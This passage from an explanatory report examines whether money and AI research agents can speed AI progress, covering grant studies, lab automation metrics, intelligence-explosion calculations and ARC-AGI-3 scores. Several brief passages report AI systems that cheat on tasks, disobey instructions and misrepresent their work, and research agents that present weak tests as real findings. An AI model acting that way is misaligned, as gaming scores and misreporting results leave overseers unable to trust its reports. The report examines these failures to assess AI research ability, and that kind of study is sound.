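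ALVINN is a small example of how money can help with an insight nobody commissioned. DARPA hadn't planned for neural networks, but it had put a fast computer in a university where a doctoral student could try one. The initiative's commercial legacy was weaker. Thinking Machines, which made its most famous parallel computer, the Connection Machine, filed for bankruptcy in 1994. When Jacob Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, he cut AI funding sharply because he doubted that expert systems would lead much further.

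### One approach or several?

The Fifth Generation project bet almost everything on logic programming. To see when spreading the money would have been better, suppose there are five candidate approaches, only one of which works, and that one would take five years on the full budget. A programme that tries them one at a time in random order, giving up on each failure after five years, needs 15 years on average.

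If it funds all five at once, each gets a fifth of the budget. The time needed is then

5 × 5^λ years

where λ is again the elasticity of research speed with respect to effort. If λ is 1, this comes to 25 years, and trying one approach at a time is better. If λ is 0.5, it comes to about 11 years, and spreading the money is better. The two strategies are equal at a λ of about 0.68. Chu and Evans's figures for highly disruptive papers would imply a λ of about 0.4, if those papers are a fair measure of insight.

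Real programmes also find it hard to abandon an approach on schedule, which favours spreading the money across more approaches. But an approach may need a minimum budget to make progress. A fifth of the Fifth Generation's money would have paid for about 20 engineers, enough to write software but probably not to build a large parallel computer.

### How far can six programmes be trusted?

People remember these programmes because they ended in triumph or embarrassment, so they are a poor sample. Less famous projects show that knowing the principles doesn't guarantee success. The Soviet Union knew the same physics as NASA, but all four launches of its N1 Moon rocket failed between 1969 and 1972. The United States spent about $1 billion and 15 years on a nuclear-powered aircraft, and cancelled it in 1961 before a reactor had powered a flight.

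Hindsight also affects which principles look established. When the US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, nobody had yet sustained a nuclear chain reaction. In 1971, by contrast, many cancer specialists believed they knew enough. If the two programmes had ended differently, historians might well describe their starting points differently too.

Given these objections, the examples support fairly limited conclusions. The successes prove that a crash programme can complete the stage after an insight within a few years. The disappointments prove that a large budget doesn't guarantee the insight, but the money may still have affected when it came. Comparisons between funded and unfunded scientists are more useful for testing whether funding affects that timing.

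### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A government that thinks a field has neglected a topic can offer money to anyone who will work on it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how well this works at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which regularly sets aside funds for proposals on narrow topics. He compared each scientist's earlier papers with the text of each call for proposals, and used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much extra money would compensate them for working on a less familiar topic.

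An earlier version of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* found that it took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or about $1 million more a year, to shift a scientist's work by one standard deviation, according to its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small change. The paper's online appendix gives the example of a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same monkeys would be a close next step, and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

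Familiarity with the topic mattered far more than the amount of money offered. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists whose past work was in the top 1 per cent for similarity to a funding call were much more likely to apply, an effect about 100 times as large as at the 80th percentile.

Myers also estimated the grants' effects by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) reports that winners published more and moved closer to the requested topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. A 30 per cent change in direction, which is common in his data, would take an expected $4 million or so.

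These figures may overstate the cost for AI. NIH staff told Myers that they often use such calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, which tend to be topics scientists already like less. A biologist who changes topic may also need new equipment, often at more than $100,000 for a single item, while an AI researcher can try a different kind of network on the same chips. But part of any new money for AI would go to higher salaries.

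Targeted grants can still be worth funding, since the published paper finds that their extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them. A funder can also pay for doctoral students, who have no old topic to leave, instead of moving established scientists. This is slower but probably cheaper, and is close to what ICOT did when it recruited engineers under 35.

### Do long, tolerant grants lead to better ideas?

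A funder can choose people and give them time instead of choosing the topic. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested this approach in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). According to MIT News, they compared American life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) investigator programme with those on standard R01 grants from the National Institutes of Health. HHMI funds a person for five years, is lenient at the first review, and gives anyone it drops two more years to wind down. An R01 grant usually lasts three to five years and pays for a specific project.

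The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. It weighted the second group to resemble the first in its earlier record. HHMI's scientists then published 39 per cent more papers than expected from the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the most-cited 1 per cent. The share of their papers in that top 1 per cent was therefore about 40 per cent higher. They also produced 35 per cent more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier work, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

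HHMI chooses its scientists carefully, however, and may spot people who are about to do their best work. Weighting by past publications can't fully remove that effect. HHMI also gives more money and prestige along with the extra time, so the study can't show which of the three matters.

Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, separated the effects of time and money by asking professors at 150 American research institutions how they would use a hypothetical grant of random size and length. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants made them more likely to expand existing projects, while smaller grants made them more likely to try something unrelated to their current work. A realistic change of 15 to 30 per cent in size or length shifted the share of professors choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage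 points.

People might use a real grant differently from how they say they would use an imaginary one, and the gap between HHMI and the NIH is larger than a change of 15 to 30 per cent. Still, the survey suggests that extending grants by a year would do little for professors who already have them. Myers and Tham think a grant's design has more effect on who applies. If they are right, part of HHMI's success came from finding the right people, and a funder seeking a paradigm-level insight in AI would have to identify such people before they had the insight.

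## Do AI systems that do research speed up progress?

AI systems already do much of the coding and experimental work in AI research, and they probably speed up progress. The size of the speedup is hard to estimate because the laboratories' figures mostly measure activity rather than progress. The most careful calculation so far suggests that better AI doesn't yet speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, but a few plausible changes to its inputs would reverse that result. There is also no clear example yet of an AI system producing a paradigm-level insight about AI.

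### Why research labour could become abundant

Training a human researcher takes years, but a company can start another copy of an AI agent in seconds. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and choose its next step, often for hours at a time. If agents could do a researcher's whole job, the supply of researchers would depend on how many chips a laboratory had for running them. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if such agents cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer's current chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ.

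AI agents are most advanced in coding. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same work.

AI systems also do well when someone else has set the goal and chosen how to measure success. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI system and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that real training runs became 52 times faster.

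In a more open-ended project, AI agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0 per cent if the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100 per cent if it did as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two people reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

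Agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and had Claude models suggest a better next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models are therefore useful for a second opinion, but following their suggestions would often have led researchers away from good choices.

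### What the laboratories measure

| Company | Measure | Figure | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80%, May 2026 | Counts lines, whatever their difficulty or value |
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level, spring 2026 | "Almost certainly an overstatement" of productivity, by its own account |
| Anthropic | Research staff's estimate of their output with Mythos Preview | 4 times their output without AI, March 2026 | A median of 130 people's guesses |
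| OpenAI | Running time of agents in the research organisation | 3.1 workdays per human workday, August 2026 | Includes time that agents spend on failed work |

Anthropic also reports how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that it completes the work with only high-level human supervision. According to Chan and colleagues, that share rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Anthropic calculated the share by dividing the work into 378 categories, weighting each by the staff time spent on it, and rating how far AI had automated it. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. It did not publish the categories or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

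If the 26 per cent now took no human time and everything else took as long as before, the same staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. Any larger gain has to come from tasks that people still lead. AI may help a great deal with those tasks, but people also have to read, judge and correct its work.

In October 2025, OpenAI set a target of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it said it had met that target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition and did the measuring itself. Its next target is an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

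An intern in this sense still needs a lot of supervision. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* adds that the 3.1-workday figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

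OpenAI's researchers were also each running more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company's records began in January 2025. This count is closer to a measure of research, but the company's chip supply also grew a lot over the same period, and OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the extra chips from that of AI. The company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than any of these figures.

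### Two questions that agents couldn't answer

The best independent test gave agents research questions that had no ready-made score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The original researchers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

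Both agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The graders criticized poorly chosen data, unclear writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents began well, with ideas much like those of the original researchers. They then tested these ideas on small datasets assembled by hand or generated artificially, got negative results, and presented them as real findings. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times and never got an acceptance. They responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

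More money would not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent and hours left. These two projects were limited by the agents' judgement about when an answer was good enough and when to start again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further tests with newer models, which may do better.

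Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025, Sakana AI's system produced three papers for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Passing such a review is limited evidence of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so a developer that submits enough papers can expect some to be accepted by luck. The original researchers in the newer test had spent months on the question and were much stricter judges.

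### When would progress sustain its own acceleration?

Even imperfect agents could matter a great deal if each generation helped to build a better one. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress speeds up through this feedback alone, with no growth in chips or human staff. Cunningham and colleagues show that it requires

return to research × (elasticity of research effort to capability) × (elasticity of capability to efficiency) > 1

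A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next models more capable. Those models add to research effort, which improves efficiency again. If this second gain is larger than 1 per cent, each cycle adds more than the last, but if it is smaller, the effect fades.

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined test score also used to compare open-weight and closed models, and treat each extra point as the same proportional gain in capability. Across past models, the index has risen by about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in training compute, which gives an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better methods have the same effect as more compute.

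The second elasticity is the one nobody has measured, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be:

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

One more index point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. When the return is 1, gaining a point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, which takes about 15 per cent more research effort, so each point has to add enough research effort to gain the next one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

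The actual gain seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI now multiplies their output by four, the average gain per point is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent. To average 15 per cent over the same 16 points, AI would have had to multiply research productivity about ninefold.

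### How much could the result change?

The fourfold figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would mean only 2 to 4 per cent per point over the same range. Extra staff output also doesn't raise research effort proportionally, because experiments need chips as well. If labour makes up a third of research effort and the supply of chips is fixed, quadrupling labour multiplies effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

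However, 9 per cent is an average, and the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold improvement came with the last eight points, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation also combines two models, because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points refer to Opus 4.8.

The threshold is just as uncertain. The table applies the formula to four estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming that research effort triples every year.

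| Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied return to research | Gain needed per index point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5-fold, pre-training of large models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold, the figure they use | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold, all stages of training | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold, all stages of training | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, even an average gain of 9 per cent would be enough. But research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. No laboratory has published how much of its research budget it spends on running agents.

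Training compute could also limit the loop. The calculation assumes that a better method always raises capability, but scale-dependent innovations need larger training runs to pay off. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, capability is

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They also give a reason for doubt. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their runs kept getting larger, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might find methods that suit small ones.

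Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note about it, and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration. The formula is more useful than the current answer because it shows which figures laboratories would have to publish to settle the question.

### The case for an intelligence explosion

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues take the possibility more seriously than most. Chan's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They argue that better software could cause one without new hardware, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

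Their central calculation starts from the point when AI systems do all the research. If the return to research then stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months.

Chan and colleagues discuss several things that could prevent this. Agents may not get enough chips for experiments, and results from small experiments may not hold for large models. Work in mathematics and coding can be checked quickly and automatically, but biology and many other fields depend on slower evidence from the real world. Some tasks may stay hard to automate. A training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are, although laboratories can keep improving a model after its main run. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on these limits mixed and partly indirect. They accept that productivity gains are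 still below the necessary threshold but think newer systems are approaching it, and they want governments to require companies to report the relevant data.

The newest calculation, which Tadepalli published on 27 October, suggests that the odds are close to even. Simpler models add all research effort into one total, which implies that enough first-year students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks. AI has to learn to do more of them, or the tasks left to humans will slow research down. It also has to do them with less computation, or a fixed stock of chips will support only a fixed number of AI researchers.

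For an explosion, the returns to both kinds of progress must exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure isn't a probability. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it may be too favourable to an explosion. A firmer result is that efficiency is the more likely limit, because it had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

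### Better transformers or new paradigms?

AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects rapid but not explosive progress, because adding agents brings more friction and repetition. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he writes that one researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could find useful work for 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions. A million of them may therefore explore far fewer directions than a million people would, much as most researchers in a crowded field choose the same popular topics.

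Some early evidence comes from a METR experiment, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars, while the returns to spending on human labour fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run.

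Lambert also thinks agents will make the industry extremely good at improving a known design, but not at finding the next one. Anthropic partly agrees. It says that ideas like the transformer arrive years apart and that most work in between is incremental, which is the kind Claude does best. But Anthropic is more optimistic, because if incremental work drives most progress, automating it should be enough to speed up progress a lot.

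Researchers disagree about what produced most of AI's past efficiency gains. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) attribute most of them to many small changes. Gundlach and colleagues credited the transformer and the Chinchilla rule with 88 per cent of the gains up to 2023. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the small changes that agents are automating account for the smaller part of past progress. Neither estimate covers insights that would give AI a new ability, such as learning safely after release.

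If AI agents can improve only some of the processes in a training run, progress would speed up at first, then slow until someone improved the others. Similarly, faster coding alone can shorten a software project only so far.

The agents in the two failed NeurIPS projects thought of promising directions but dropped them after small, poor tests. This weakness would matter even more in a search for new paradigms, because many important ideas in AI looked weak at first. A large workforce of agents with this habit could reject such an idea thousands of times.

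Agents could still help new paradigms indirectly. An unfamiliar design often looks worse than a transformer because nobody has written fast software for it, and agents are best at speeding up software. If they can do this work in days, when it once took a team of engineers months, researchers could test unusual ideas more fairly, even ideas no agent would have thought of.

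## Are the remaining obstacles engineering problems or missing insights?

Since early 2025, engineering has removed some obstacles that critics thought would need a new idea. AI systems can now work out the rules of unfamiliar games and complete tasks that take an expert hours, apparently thanks to more training and better handling of memory. They still don't get better at a job over months the way a person does, and nobody knows whether more engineering will fix that.

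### How the answer changes a forecast

Resources shorten engineering work more reliably than they shorten the search for an insight, so forecasts depend on which of the two remains. Suppose there is an even chance that current methods are enough for transformative AI, and that the remaining engineering takes four years, or two with more resources. If a fundamental insight is also missing, finding it adds an average of 20 years. The expected wait is

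engineering time + (chance that an insight is missing × time to find it)

or 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 years. More resources reduce this to 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 12 years if they have no effect on the search, and to 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 years if they halve it. The table repeats the calculation for other odds.

| Chance that an insight is missing | Expected wait now | More resources, same search | More resources, search halved |
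| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 14 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 22 years | 20 years | 11 years |

If resources speed up only the engineering, someone who thinks an insight is probably not missing would expect them to cut the wait by a third (first row). Someone who thinks an insight probably is missing would expect a cut of only 9 per cent (last row).

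Averages also hide how different the two cases are. With today's resources, the wait is four years in one case and averages 24 years in the other. If the two cases are equally likely, a forecaster could honestly quote either an even chance within four years or an average wait of 14 years.

The example simplifies reality by starting the search for new ideas only after the engineering is complete. Researchers are already searching, and if AI systems take over much of the research, engineering progress could itself shorten the search. Past crash programmes are little help in choosing between the last two columns.

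### What leading researchers expect

The times in the table refer to somewhat different goals, but most are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

| Person or group | Date | View of current methods | Time given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | February 2026 | Probably enough, or nearly enough | Even odds of one to three years, 90% within ten |
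| AI Futures Project, a forecasting group | April 2025 | Enough to automate AI research, which then finds the rest | Superintelligence around the end of 2027, in one scenario |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2026 | May need one or two more breakthroughs | 50% by 2030 |
| Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla | October 2025 | Leave several hard but solvable problems | About ten years |
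| Ilya Sutskever, SSI | November 2025 | Will keep improving but lack something important | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | January 2025 | Language models won't lead to human-level AI | Three to five years until another approach replaces them |

Amodei made the fullest case for current methods in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In a 2017 document, he had argued that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic factors: computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, a training goal that keeps working at larger scale, and numerical stability. He thinks everything since then fits that argument. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text, but GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. He expects reinforcement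 learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks.

Amodei's main technical doubt is about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He is almost certain that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to such work, and says they already do to a large extent. But he sells these systems, so he has a commercial interest in this view. Laboratories also use most of their research compute for experiments, which they wouldn't do if technique hardly mattered. Some of those experiments, though, may only settle details of data and stability, which are on his list.

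OpenAI's research leaders rely more on automation to overcome the remaining obstacles. Jakub Pachocki co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI systems can do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. The paper lists new paradigms among the advances that such research might produce. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, thousands of automated researchers invent a new form of memory for their successors. The group has since moved its forecasts both later and earlier. On this view, an insight may well be missing, but AI systems could find it instead of people.

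Sutskever's main objection is that models generalise far worse than people. His example is a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He also thinks the search for something better needs a lot of computing power but not the largest clusters, because the experiments behind AlexNet and the transformer were small. If he is right, the "same search" column is more accurate for a laboratory that already has plenty of chips.

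Karpathy is closer to the engineering side than his ten-year forecast for AGI suggests. He thinks the remaining problems are difficult but solvable, and bases the forecast on how long similar problems have taken before. In October 2025 he had found coding agents of little use for his own project, but in January 2026 he reported that they were writing about 80 per cent of his code. He did not give a new date for AGI at that time.

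Hassabis named learning from a few examples, continual learning and better long-term memory as possible gaps. Genewein and other colleagues of his at Google DeepMind are similarly undecided. They think progress could continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade. By then, effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the efficiency of methods, would be about 1,000 times today's. But they say the current paradigm might equally reach its natural limits by then.

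### What the AAAI survey measured

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, March 2025). This is the most quoted evidence that researchers doubt scaling.

The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 per cent worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research. About a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 55 per cent answered those on reasoning and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76 per cent is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

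The question is also narrower than many summaries suggest. Hassabis could have answered "unlikely" because he thinks scaling may need one or two additions, yet he gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030. The result is evidence of doubt about scaling alone, but only weak evidence about how long AGI will take.

Such views can quickly become hard to interpret. AAAI also reports that 62 per cent of respondents thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. By 2026, AI systems were writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A neural network writes these proofs and a symbolic program checks them, so both supporters and critics of symbolic AI can cite them as evidence for their view.

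### Learning on the job

The Decoder reports that the AAAI panel listed continual learning among the abilities AI systems lacked, along with long-term planning and a structured memory of past events. Patel gives an example. Language models do about a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from his transcripts, but he still hires people because he can't train a model over six months as he would train an editor.

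Amodei replies that a model can learn a good deal from its context, the text it is given. A million tokens take a person days or weeks to read, and a coding agent can read a whole codebase before it starts. Patel objects that code is a special case because programmers have already written down most of what a newcomer needs, whereas an editor's sense of what an audience likes isn't in any file.

Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem, since developers have to train on longer texts and find enough memory to serve them. Kimi K3 needs about 27 gigabytes per million tokens. At that rate, a single conversation of ten million tokens would need about 270 gigabytes, more than three H100 chips can hold. Even with enough memory, a model that can look up every past correction may not have learned to avoid the mistake.

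Current products mostly work around the problem with saved notes, searchable files and summaries of earlier conversations. A few do learn after release. In 2025, the coding company Cursor began retraining the model behind its autocomplete several times a day, using records of which suggestions programmers accepted. This method needs a simple signal of success from a great many users, which one editor working for one employer can't provide.

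All of these gains came from engineering. Researchers have also proposed more fundamental changes, such as Google's Nested Learning (November 2025), in which different parts of a network learn at different speeds. No frontier developer is known to use it. In February 2026, Amodei saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but he thought AI could make most of the remaining progress without it.

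### Learning from less data

Language models need far more text than people do. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 150 million words in 20 years. GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 20 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many.

Amodei calls this a genuine puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. A language model starts from random numbers, while a human brain starts with structure from evolution, so he places pre-training somewhere between evolution and individual learning. Patel asks why companies build special training environments to teach models to use Excel or a web browser if the finished models learn so well during use. Amodei answers that companies want models to generalise from a broad range of practice, not to learn each program separately.

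LeCun includes vision when he counts the data a child learns from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and its eyes have sent its brain perhaps two million bytes a second, or about 10¹⁴ bytes in all. GLM-5's training text is about the same size, at four bytes a token. LeCun concludes that text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world and that AI should learn from video instead. By his count, people need less text partly because they get so much other data.

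Developers have done little to close this gap in pre-training because text has been cheap compared with the cost of running a larger model. If the supply of new text becomes a serious limit, they will have more reason to look for a way for models to learn from less. They have made their progress so far without one, but they may still need one for further progress.

### Reliable work on long tasks

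An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without an error, if errors are independent. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 90 per cent. Karpathy, who led the work on self-driving software at Tesla, thinks each such improvement takes about as much work as the one before, which would make reliability a long engineering job.

Progress has still been fast. Chan and colleagues say that in 2023 the best systems could complete only AI research tasks that take seconds, but now they can complete some that take experts hours or days. Amodei recalls that scores on OSWorld, which tests how well AI systems use ordinary computer programs, rose from about 15 per cent to between 65 and 70 per cent in 15 months.

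Much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, which teaches models to reason at length, test their work and correct mistakes. OpenAI's o1 introduced this to a wide public in September 2024. It is debatable whether this was a new idea. Reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning were both well known, and the combination fits into existing models, which makes it an incremental technique by the definition used here. But it also changed what models learn in part of their training, and making older models larger had not had the same effect.

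Reliability is still uneven. Chan and colleagues list systems that disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. More training may reduce such failures, but cheating is harder to fix this way because a model can learn to satisfy the scoring rule without doing the work.

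### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1 per cent to 63

François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system adapts to problems it hasn't seen before. In 2025, he argued that larger models alone had stopped making progress on them, and that the gains since 2024 came from "test-time adaptation", in which a system adjusts itself to each new problem (The Decoder). *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version of this idea, in which a program proposes a solution to a puzzle, gets feedback and revises it repeatedly. The 2025 contest attracted 1,455 teams, but the best score was 24 per cent.

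ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore, infer the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every frontier model scored below 1 per cent at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 leading at 0.50 per cent. Newer models did no better that spring. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent, according to the blogger ddxgz.

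On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools it can use and what it remembers between requests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's model, and it lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. If ARC Prize made no important changes to this harness after March, the best score rose more than a hundredfold in under six months.

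No publicly known insight explains the jump. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, all established parts of model development. Scale was probably important too. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports that Huang, the head of Nvidia, said OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of his company's Grace Blackwell units. But OpenAI could be keeping an important new idea secret.

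The sudden rise in scores doesn't require a new insight. ARC Prize observed that frontier models tend either to get a game's rules wrong or, once they get them right, to play about as efficiently as people. Gradual progress in working out the rules could therefore leave scores near zero for a long time and then raise them sharply. Reasoning effort also made a large difference. Astra scored 17.5 per cent on the low setting, 38.6 on medium and 62.7 on the maximum, although it scored 35.2 with reasoning switched off.

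ARC Prize also ran Astra with a second harness, which carries over the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At maximum effort, the score rose from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent with no change to the model's parameters. This result isn't comparable with the launch scores, but it does show the harness's effect on Astra. Much of the model's apparent difficulty in adapting was therefore a memory limit that ordinary software could remove.

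With the second harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. That is strong evidence that it learns from little experience within a game. But Astra cost at least 15 times as much per game as the human players. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per attempted game, while the standard run cost $26,098 for at most 135 games, the number in the whole benchmark.

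### Do the gains carry over to open-ended work?

ARC Prize itself says that beating the test doesn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had neither, and the agents failed. Those agents were older than Astra, though, so their failures don't show that the gap remains.

Critics quoted in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. The special harness can't explain the rise to 62.7 per cent, because Astra achieved that score with the standard harness. Practice on similar games might explain part of the rise. ARC Prize has made some of its games public, and a developer could build thousands like them for reinforcement learning. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra may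 be worse at adapting to problems that nobody has thought to imitate.

Productivity is a harder test than benchmarks because real work includes the parts that benchmarks leave out. Patel cites a 2025 trial in which experienced developers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20 per cent slower. In February 2026, Amodei said the benefit at Anthropic was unmistakable, but he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20 per cent, up from about 5 per cent six months earlier. A month later, Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had quadrupled their own output. These two estimates measure different things, and they are so far apart that neither should be used to measure progress towards AGI.

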